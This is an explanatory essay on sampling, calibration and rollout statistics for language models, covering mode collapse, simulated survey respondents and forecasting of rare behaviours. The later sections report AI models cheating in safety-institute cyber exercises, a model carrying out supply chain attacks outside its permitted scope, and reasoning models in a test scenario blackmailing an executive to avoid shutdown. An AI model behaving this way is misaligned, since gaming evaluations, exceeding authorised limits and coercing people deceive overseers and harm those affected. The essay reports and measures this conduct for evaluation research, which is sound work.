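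*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared the two formats on a larger scale. It tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, asking for either 1,000 values in one reply or one value in each of 1,000 separate calls. In single replies, the median model passed a statistical test on 7 per cent of the distributions and the best model on 40 per cent. In separate calls, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution.

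They also measured how far, on average, the model's values would have to move to match the right distribution. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, this distance was about 0.01 in single replies and 0.15 in separate calls. A model that answered 0.5 every time would have a distance of 0.25. For a coin that should give 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, eight of the eleven models had distances between 0.27 and 0.32 in separate calls. Always answering 1 would give about 0.3, so most of these models probably answered 1 nearly every time, even at temperature 1. *Failure to Mix* (2025) also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven other models did poorly at simulating a biased coin.

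The problem affects ordinary work such as writing exams. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 per cent of the correct answers at C and 4.5 per cent at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8 per cent at B and 5.5 per cent at D.

Gu and colleagues found that the strongest models could convert random numbers supplied in the prompt into draws from another standard distribution, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain these failures. According to Zhao and colleagues, the usual solution is to have the model write a short program that calls a random number generator.

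Some of the bias may come from people. In the surveys in the previous section, 28 per cent of people picked 7 when asked for a number from 0 to 9. A model that reproduced their answers would be well calibrated to people but not to a ten-sided die. A prompt that asks for "a random number" doesn't specify which of the two the model should simulate.

### Before and after post-training

Researchers measure a model's calibration on questions with known answers by grouping its answers by probability and checking what share of each group is correct. If the model is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are correct. OpenAI's 2023 "GPT-4 Technical Report" includes this test on multiple-choice exam questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often its answers were right, and post-training made the match worse.

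Gu and colleagues measured a similar change in OLMo 3, a newer open model. They asked the model for a random digit, with extended reasoning switched off, and recorded the probabilities of the first token. The table shows these probabilities as percentages.

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
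| Post-trained model | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.1 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

One way to summarise each row is by its effective number of options, which is one divided by the probability that two independent draws give the same digit. That probability is the sum of the squared digit probabilities. The effective number is 10 for ten equally likely digits, 9.3 for the base model and 1.9 for the post-trained model.

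The two results concern different things. GPT-4's probabilities became less accurate at predicting whether its answers were true, while OLMo's moved further from the frequencies of die rolls. The OLMo figures also come from a single kind of request. In both cases, though, the base model's token probabilities were closer to the relevant frequencies.

Post-training may affect a model's stated probabilities less than its token probabilities. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict how people's answers to a question are distributed. For post-trained models, written percentages such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%" were consistently closer to the human answers than the models' token probabilities for the options. A post-trained model can therefore describe a distribution it wouldn't reproduce when answering the question itself.

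### How a reward concentrates probability

Much of post-training rewards a model for answers that people prefer, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the base model's probability for an answer $y$ to some prompt, $\pi(y)$ the new model's probability, and $r(y)$ the reward. Training tries to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

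where the first sum is the average reward, the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the total that makes the probabilities sum to one. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives $r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta \ln Z$, and put that into $J$:

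$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The sum in the second is another Kullback–Leibler divergence, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescales. If one answer has a reward $\Delta$ higher than another's, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. In the story about the visitor, suppose that each word is a complete answer and that raters slightly prefer spies, so "spy" earns 0.2 more than each of the other two words.

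| Penalty $\beta$ | Doctor | Spy | Ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.76 | 0.07 |
| 0.02 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 |

When $\beta$ is small, a slight preference for spy stories is enough to make nearly every visitor a spy. The raters may have liked spy stories only a little more and still wanted to read about a doctor sometimes.

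This formula describes the optimum, which real training may not reach. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) note that the same form underlies direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They add that more preference data would not remove this kind of narrowing, because the narrowing is part of the objective.

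### Raters' preference for familiar text

In the table, "doctor" and "ghost" have the same reward, and their probabilities stay in the ratio 5 to 2 for every $\beta$. A reward alone therefore shouldn't reduce the variety among equally good answers, but post-trained models often lose this variety too. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked five times for a joke about coffee and gave the same pun each time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

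Their explanation is that raters prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They model the reward as the answer's real merit plus a bonus for being probable under the base model:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln \pi_0(y)$$

With this reward, the best distribution becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, this is the same as whole-text sharpening with a power of $1+\alpha/\beta$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and doctors become more common, as they did at a temperature of 0.5, even though raters don't prefer doctors as such.

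To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of rated answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness score to the answer that was more probable under a base model. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

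These values are good evidence that the preference exists, but they don't show how much narrowing it causes. *Verbalized Sampling* used log-probability per token for the estimate, whereas the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer. Two equally correct answers may also differ in quality, since the more probable one might be clearer or better organised. Replacing people with AI judges might not help either. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites work by Wataoka and colleagues in which language-model judges preferred text they found easy to predict, whoever had written it.

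Researchers also disagree about which stage of post-training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to predict example answers, preserved variety and DPO then reduced it. After post-training, all the sampled answers had the same meaning for 40 to 79 per cent of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, though agreement isn't a fault if the shared answer is true. But Skobelev and colleagues cite work by Karouzos and colleagues in which some families of models lost the most variety during supervised fine-tuning and others during DPO. They also cite a study in which reinforcement learning reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

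### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes and the probability of each, instead of one joke. The researchers argue that the most probable reply to a request for one joke is a stock joke, while the most probable reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list that resembles what the base model learned.

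The test covered poems, stories and jokes, with 100 prompts for each and 30 answers per prompt. The table gives the diversity scores, averaged over the models. A higher score means that the answers to a prompt differ more in meaning.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

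Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but just asking for five answers accounts for 59 to 89 per cent of the gain. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many possible answers, GPT-4o scored 92.8 per cent on the paper's measure of coverage when the prompt asked for up to 100 answers, and 87.2 per cent when it also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 92.4 per cent without probabilities and 93.8 per cent with them.

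More variety doesn't guarantee the right frequencies. A model that gives five different jokes in every reply could show more variety than people would. If the model lists possible answers with a probability for each, and a program draws one using those probabilities, the resulting frequencies depend on how accurately the model stated the distribution.

### Similar answers from different models

If post-training pushes different models towards familiar answers, they may all give the same ones. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) examined this with 100 open-ended prompts from real users. They collected 50 replies to each prompt from each of 25 models, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9. They then converted each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, with identical replies scoring 1.

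In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's replies to the same prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. When Jiang and colleagues asked models for a metaphor about time, most replies described time as a river, and a smaller group as a weaver.

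Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, questioned what these scores show. The original paper compared them with the similarity between replies to unrelated prompts, which is about 0.11. But two replies to the same prompt share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. In the original data, same-prompt pairs with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them scored above 0.8. The effect is smaller against this stricter reference but doesn't disappear, since the original paper's same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas.

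The reanalysis also gives a different account of the metaphors for time. Of the original replies that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained, from 43 models, 90.2 per cent used the river and only 3.3 per cent used weaving, while the rest used many other images, each of them rare. Of 750 new replies from 15 more recent models, 80.5 per cent used the river. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried.

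Rewording the prompt helped somewhat. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea accounted for about 35 per cent of the replies that the researchers could classify, down from 48 per cent, averaged over the twelve topics. The number of different ideas didn't change significantly.

Neither paper shows whether the models compare time to a river more often than people do, because neither has a matching set of human answers. People have made this comparison since ancient times, so a faithful simulation of them would also make it often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors online for a small pilot but didn't use the results because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

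### Simulated survey respondents

Surveys provide the human frequencies that the metaphor experiments lack. A model can match the average answer to a survey question without matching how often people give each answer. If half of the respondents choose 1 on a scale from 1 to 5 and half choose 5, a model that always answers 3 has the right average but gives an answer that no respondent chose.

Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They asked six models to write 1,000 short descriptions each of a person in a coat, drawing the heights from a bell curve with a mean of 169 centimetres and a standard deviation of 10. The models' means were close to the target, between 171 and 173 centimetres, but their standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6, so very short and very tall people were almost absent. Other features were further off. In one model's descriptions 97 per cent of the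 people were women, and in another's 96 per cent of the coats were green, although seven colours should have been equally common.

A simulation can also match the distribution of answers to each question but miss how those answers are related, such as whether people who oppose one policy also oppose another. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study by Bisbee and colleagues in which simulated respondents matched overall survey results but not the variation between individuals or the statistical relationships between answers. They also cite Xie and colleagues, who found too little variation in the answers of 15 models across seven surveys.

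SimBench is a broader test of whether models can predict how a group of people divides over a question. It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, personality questionnaires and choices between gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. The score depends on the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If $P$ is the human distribution, $Q$ the model's and $U$ a uniform one, the basic form is

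$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

If people split 70 to 30 and the model predicts 80 to 20, the distances are 0.1 and 0.2, so the score is 50. A perfect prediction scores 100, and treating every option as equally likely scores 0. (The benchmark itself divides by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula breaks down when people are evenly split.)

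The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, where a uniform guess scores 0. Most scored below 20, and ten scored below 0. Larger models did better, but letting a model reason for longer made little difference. Models predicted ordinary opinion surveys fairly well but did very badly on conspiracy beliefs, ratings of jokes and a questionnaire about manipulative attitudes. They also did worse when asked about a particular group instead of everyone, especially groups defined by how religious they are.

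Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models with their post-trained versions. On questions where people mostly agreed, post-training raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people's answers became more spread out, and reached zero when the entropy was about 80 per cent of the maximum. On the questions that divided people most, post-training lowered the score. The correlation between the gain and the entropy was −0.94. This fits the reward derivation, since moving probability towards one answer raises the score when people agree but lowers it when they don't.

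However, Hu and colleagues tested the two versions differently. They used the token probabilities of the options for base models but had the post-trained models write out percentages, which could explain some of the change. More importantly, neither method generates respondents one at a time, so a good SimBench score doesn't show that a thousand rollouts would reproduce the human split. The newest models tested were from early 2025.

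The experiments by Skobelev and colleagues come closer to measuring the variety of generated answers. They use the probability that two independent draws coincide, which they call the collision probability, and compare the model's value with the human one:

$$R = \frac{\sum_a q(a)^2}{\sum_a p(a)^2}$$

where $p$ is the human distribution and $q$ the model's. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers vary too much. If people choose three options with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a model gives them 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02, the ratio is $0.817/0.38 = 2.15$.

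Researchers tested four small post-trained models, with 2 to 4 billion weights, on three large surveys: the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After supervised fine-tuning on enough real survey answers, all four had median ratios close to 1 on all three surveys. The researchers also compared the variety of the models' solutions to programming problems with the variety of human solutions. Some models started with too much variety and others with too little (ratios from 0.74 to 1.64), and fine-tuning moved the ratios of both groups towards 1.

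This is good news for simulation, because it shows that the narrowing isn't permanent. It also follows from the theory of log loss. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

$$\Big|\sum_a q(a)^2 - \sum_a p(a)^2\Big| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

where the right-hand side contains the divergence that supervised training reduces. If training brings the divergence down to 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1.

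A model can have a ratio of 1 and still give the wrong answers. If 70 per cent of people say yes and 30 per cent say no, a model with the opposite split also has a ratio of 1. A small divergence rules out this error, but the divergence from a real population is hard to measure. The method also needs real answers for training, which limits its use for surveys that nobody has carried out. Fine-tuning may still help with such surveys, since Xie and colleagues found that training one model on 1,000 survey records made its overall results more realistic on surveys it had not trained on.

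Better prompts can sometimes reproduce real frequencies as well as fine-tuning does. Zhang and colleagues simulated conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate part of a two-dollar payment to a children's charity, and compared the donations with those from 200 real conversations. With ordinary prompts, the simulated donations didn't match the real ones well. When the model listed several possible replies at each turn and a program drew one, GPT-4.1 matched the distribution of real donations about as well as a smaller model fine-tuned on real conversations. DeepSeek-R1 matched the median donation better than the fine-tuned model did. The simulated people still used more complicated language than real ones.

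### Worlds with only one correct next state

The answers in a simulated survey should vary somewhat. In a text game with fixed rules, however, the current state and the player's action determine the next state, so a perfect simulator would give the correct next state a probability of 1, and any spread over different states is error.

*Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd et al., 2024) tested GPT-4 on 31 text-based games, each built around a piece of scientific or common-sense knowledge. GPT-4 was given a list of all the objects and their properties, the player's action and, in most versions of the test, the rules, and had to write the new state. For example, if the player turns on a tap above a sink that contains a cup, the tap changes to "on" and the cup fills with water.

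When the state should have changed, GPT-4 got the whole change right at most 59.9 per cent of the time. It was right up to 77.1 per cent of the time on the direct effects of an action, such as the tap turning on, but at most 49.7 per cent of the time on changes that the environment causes by itself, such as the cup filling. Most mistakes involved arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as working out a temperature.

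Wang and colleagues calculate that a simulation with 59.9 per cent accuracy per step would be fully correct after ten steps less than 1 per cent of the time. They gave GPT-4 the correct state before every step instead of testing ten steps in a row, so this estimate depends on the same assumptions as LeCun's argument about compounding errors.

These figures are outdated, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. In 2026, Gu and colleagues tested current models on a fully determined process. They gave the models the code of a simple pseudo-random number generator and a seed, and asked them to work out the output without running the program. The strongest models could do this by writing out each step, though they could still fail when the calculation became more complicated. A model could use this method to draw random digits, but each digit would require a long calculation.

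Narrowing a model's output distribution can help when the simulated world allows only one correct next state, even though it harms survey simulations. If the model gives the correct state a probability of 0.6 and divides the rest among many wrong ones, a lower temperature or greedy decoding will produce the correct state more often. But if a wrong state has the highest probability, the same change makes the model repeat that mistake in nearly every rollout.

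## What a set of rollouts can and cannot show

When researchers estimate an outcome distribution by counting rollouts, the counts vary between batches, even with the same model, prompt and settings. The story about the visitor ends in an arrest with probability 0.26, but one batch of 100 stories might contain 22 arrests and the next 31.

### Sampling error

If an outcome has a true rate $p$ and a program generates $n$ independent rollouts, the observed share typically misses $p$ by about one standard error:

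$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With a true rate of 30 per cent and 100 rollouts, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. About 95 per cent of batches fall within two standard errors of the true rate, so a single batch could give a rate from 21 to 39 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many rollouts. For a thousand visitor stories the standard error is 1.4 points, which is small enough to distinguish a rate of 26 per cent from one of 35, but not from one of 27.

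The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, counted how often models cheated in its cybersecurity exercises. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 11 to 17 per cent. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4 per cent of runs. If it had about as many runs, the difference of 2.7 points has a standard error of 2.2, so chance could easily explain it. Claude Mythos Preview's 7.8 per cent is about three standard errors below GPT-5.4's figure, a gap that chance rarely produces.

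These calculations assume that the runs are independent. Separate rollouts from one prompt are independent, but rollouts from a few prompts contain less information about prompts in general than the same number spread over many prompts. Suppose a researcher generates ten rollouts from each of ten prompts, and the behaviour appears in every rollout from three prompts and in none from the other seven. The count is again 30 out of 100, but for estimating the rate on new prompts of the same kind, it amounts to only ten observations, with a standard error of 14.5 points. If AISI's 475 runs covered few tasks, the uncertainty is larger than 1.6 points.

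When a tester stops can also distort the reported rate. A tester who generates rollouts until the behaviour first appears, then reports one divided by the number of rollouts, will report 52 per cent on average when the true rate is 30 per cent. AISI has released a tool called optstop that instead adds runs where the estimate is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough.

### When the behaviour never appears

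If ten rollouts contain no case of some behaviour, the observed rate is zero. Putting zero into the formula gives a standard error of zero too, as if ten rollouts had settled the matter. A better method is to ask which true rates would make an empty batch surprising. A behaviour with rate $p$ is absent from all $n$ rollouts with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound:

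$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour appears in none of 100 rollouts, the 95 per cent upper bound on its rate is 2.95 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than one in twenty batches of 100 would show no cases. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent probability that the rate is below 3 per cent, because that probability also depends on how likely the behaviour seemed before the test.

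| Rollouts | Standard error at a true rate of 30% (points) | Upper bound after no occurrences (%) | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10,000 behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 25.9 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 63 |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 95 |

A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 100 rollouts. A batch of 10,000 contains one case on average, but has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. In a million conversations we should expect about a hundred cases.

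A few developers do run tests large enough to find such behaviours. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal tasks for its coding agent Codex and reported that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 and 73. For rare events the standard error of a count is about its square root, so the difference of 39 has a standard error of about 10 and is unlikely to be chance. Astra's rate is about one flag in 1,600 tasks, and a test with 100 tasks would have produced no flags 94 per cent of the time. Detection errors matter a great deal when a behaviour is this rare. If the checks wrongly flagged one harmless task in 2,000, they would produce 27 flags without any misbehaviour.

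### At least one success

When only one of many attempts needs to be correct, researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. For a question with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

The true $p$ is unknown, so the usual estimate uses $n$ attempts, of which $c$ succeeded. It is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain at least one success:

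$$\text{estimate} = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 successes in 10 attempts and $k = 5$, this gives $1 - 56/252 = 0.78$. Putting the observed 20 per cent into the first formula gives 0.67. That method's estimates are too low on average because the curve flattens as $p$ rises, so an overestimate of $p$ adds less to the result than an equal underestimate takes away.

Models with the same average single-attempt success rate can differ greatly in pass@k. A model that solves each problem in 10 per cent of attempts has a pass@50 of 99.5 per cent. A model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass@50 is only 10 per cent.

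One success shows that a model has a capability if luck couldn't produce the same result. Random guessing has a 94 per cent chance of getting a four-option question right at least once in ten attempts, so a correct answer among the ten doesn't show that a model knows the answer. Breaking into a realistic computer network takes a long series of correct steps, so a single success is strong evidence of capability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The first success established the capability, and the other eleven helped to show that it is reliable, because a model with a success rate below about 78 per cent would have less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding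 twelve times in a row.

Failures and refusals are weaker evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same test, but if it also had 12 attempts, that record would be compatible with a success rate of up to 22 per cent. AISI says its results show the models' minimum capabilities. A refusal is also one draw from a distribution. If a model refuses a request 99 per cent of the time, someone who regenerates the reply 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Even if the model refused every time, a different prompt or further training might get it to answer.

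### Forecasting behaviour too rare to observe

The bound of $3/n$ describes the average query, but a few queries may be far more likely than the rest to produce a harmful answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate from a small test how bad the worst queries will be in a much larger deployment. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, and they tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models.

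They start from a query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. If $n$ users each send one query, and query $i$ has elicitation probability $p_i$, the chance that the behaviour occurs at least once is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

This is pass@k with a separate success rate for each attempt. It can be large even when every $p_i$ is tiny. For 100,000 queries, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, it is 86 per cent.

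Measuring such small probabilities by counting rollouts would take far too long. For most experiments, Jones and colleagues instead chose one specific harmful sentence for each topic and used the chain rule to calculate its probability, which needs only one pass through the network. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. For each test query, turn the elicitation probability into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$.
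2. For the ten highest scores, record what fraction of the test queries score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line that relates the logarithm of this fraction to the score.
4. Extend the line to fractions too small to appear in the test.

If the line has slope $a$ and intercept $b$, the score that one query in $n$ exceeds satisfies

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b \qquad\text{so}\qquad \psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

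(The paper prints a minus sign before $b$ in the second formula, which is a slip.)

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has a probability above $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third in magnitude, from 6 to 4. If the trend follows a straight line on log-log axes, the exponent shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries.

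| One query in | Elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | test |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | test |
| 10,000 | 0.0022 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | forecast |

No query in the test had more than a tiny chance of producing the behaviour, but the worst of 100,000 queries should produce it about once in every 60 answers.

The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, the same one that supplied the noise in the Gumbel-max trick. Far out in its upper tail, the probability of exceeding $x$ is

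$$1-\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right) \approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$$

and the logarithm of the right-hand side is a straight line in $x$. The theory doesn't say that elicitation scores belong to this family instead of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with scaling laws and then rely on how well the forecasts do.

The main test used 100,000 queries on each of 19 topics about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries from samples of at most 1,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts about 90,000 queries from samples of 900. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse. Its forecasts were too low 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight-line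 method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. So most forecasts were useful, but some were wrong by a factor of thousands.

Measuring the probability of a single target sentence also misses every other way of giving the same information. Jones and colleagues checked this by sampling 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking for a keyword. The average forecast error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, but the probabilities were larger and the forecasts reached only 10,000 queries. In a separate multiple-choice experiment about actions such as seeking power, forecasts of the highest probability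 were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve.

Only the top ten queries determine the line, so a different sample can give a quite different forecast, and in a test of 100 queries those ten may not belong to the extreme tail at all. The forecast also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, but attackers change their approach when one fails. If one user in 50,000 writes in a style that triggers the behaviour for some unrelated reason, a test of 1,000 queries has a 2 per cent chance of including such a user, and otherwise the data contain no sign of the problem. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test, but real deployments handle billions of queries a day.

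### Finding out which sentence mattered

Rollouts can also help explain a decision. A reader may assume that a sentence in a reasoning model's written working gives the reason for its action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested such readings by resampling whole sentences, rather than single tokens as in Forking Paths Analysis.

Macar and colleagues' main case is a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. They took four open reasoning models and collected 20 rollouts ending in blackmail from each. For every sentence in these rollouts, they kept the text before it and generated 100 new continuations, at a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95. Another language model sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the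 shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Let $p$ be the outcome distribution with the original sentence in place, and $p'$ the distribution when the model writes a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The importance of the sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $p$ from $p'$, which is zero if the replacement leaves the outcome distribution unchanged.

This is an experiment because all the continuations share the same text up to the chosen position, and only the random draw decides which sentence comes next, much as a clinical trial assigns patients to treatments at random. A correlation alone doesn't show that a sentence affected the outcome. When Macar and colleagues also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already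 determined the answer. By contrast, "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by up to 7.5 percentage points.

A model may write a deleted idea again a few sentences later, which makes the idea look unimportant. Macar and colleagues kept resampling at each place where the idea came back, and they define an idea's resilience as the number of rounds it survived. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned.

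Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats of divergence, which means that the probability of any outcome changed by less than 4 percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan mattered more. In this scenario, the statements about survival were probably not the cause of the blackmail.

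The second measure of importance is more prone to confounding than the first. It keeps only the continuations in which an idea never returns. Because this selection depends on what happened after the draw, those continuations may also differ from the others in other ways. However, a separate check supports the result, since inserting extra sentences about self-preservation also hardly changed the rate of blackmail.

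Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether self-preservation plays a role. The prompt already mentions the shutdown, so the network can use that fact whether or not the reasoning repeats it. The experiment also started only from rollouts that ended in blackmail, all in one scenario. Covering more scenarios would take a lot of computation. If each piece of reasoning had 50 sentences, the first round of resampling alone would take 400,000 continuations.

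### Why the model's own text makes a better test

Earlier researchers often edited a model's reasoning by hand, for example by inserting a sentence of doubt. Macar and colleagues compared this with letting the model write many possible next sentences and keeping those that expressed doubt, or another idea they wanted to test. Handwritten sentences, sentences from other models, and sentences the same model wrote in a different context mostly had effects near zero. Sentences the model wrote at that point in its reasoning had larger effects, and some eliminated the blackmail.

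A handwritten sentence may be something the model would almost never produce at that point. The rollout then continues from a context outside the model's usual range, so it provides little evidence about the model's ordinary behaviour. The model may also ignore or contradict the sentence. In the blackmail scenario, 24.5 per cent of the handwritten sentences had no effect on the text immediately after them, compared with 11.4 per cent of the resampled ones. Sampling sentences at that point and selecting them for their meaning is more useful, because it shows how rollouts from this context differ when the model happens to express doubt.

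The advantage doesn't hold on maths problems, where 32.3 per cent of the resampled sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 9.2 per cent of the handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

Longer passages can also influence the answer when moved to another prompt. The team gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B exam questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and chose 40 pieces of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each to a prompt without the hint and generated 100 endings. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the wrong answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. So the hint had biased many small steps, and a reader would probably not find a single false statement that explains the wrong answer.

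### A rate belongs to its test

AISI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra shows how much a rate can depend on the test. In simulated security exercises, the model completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Even with only 50 independent runs of each model, the difference would be about three standard errors.

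Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, but in a smaller set of tests. A model with Sol's rate would have about a 7 per cent chance of completing none in 40 runs, so if the set was that small, the result may be only weak evidence that GPT-5.5's rate is lower.

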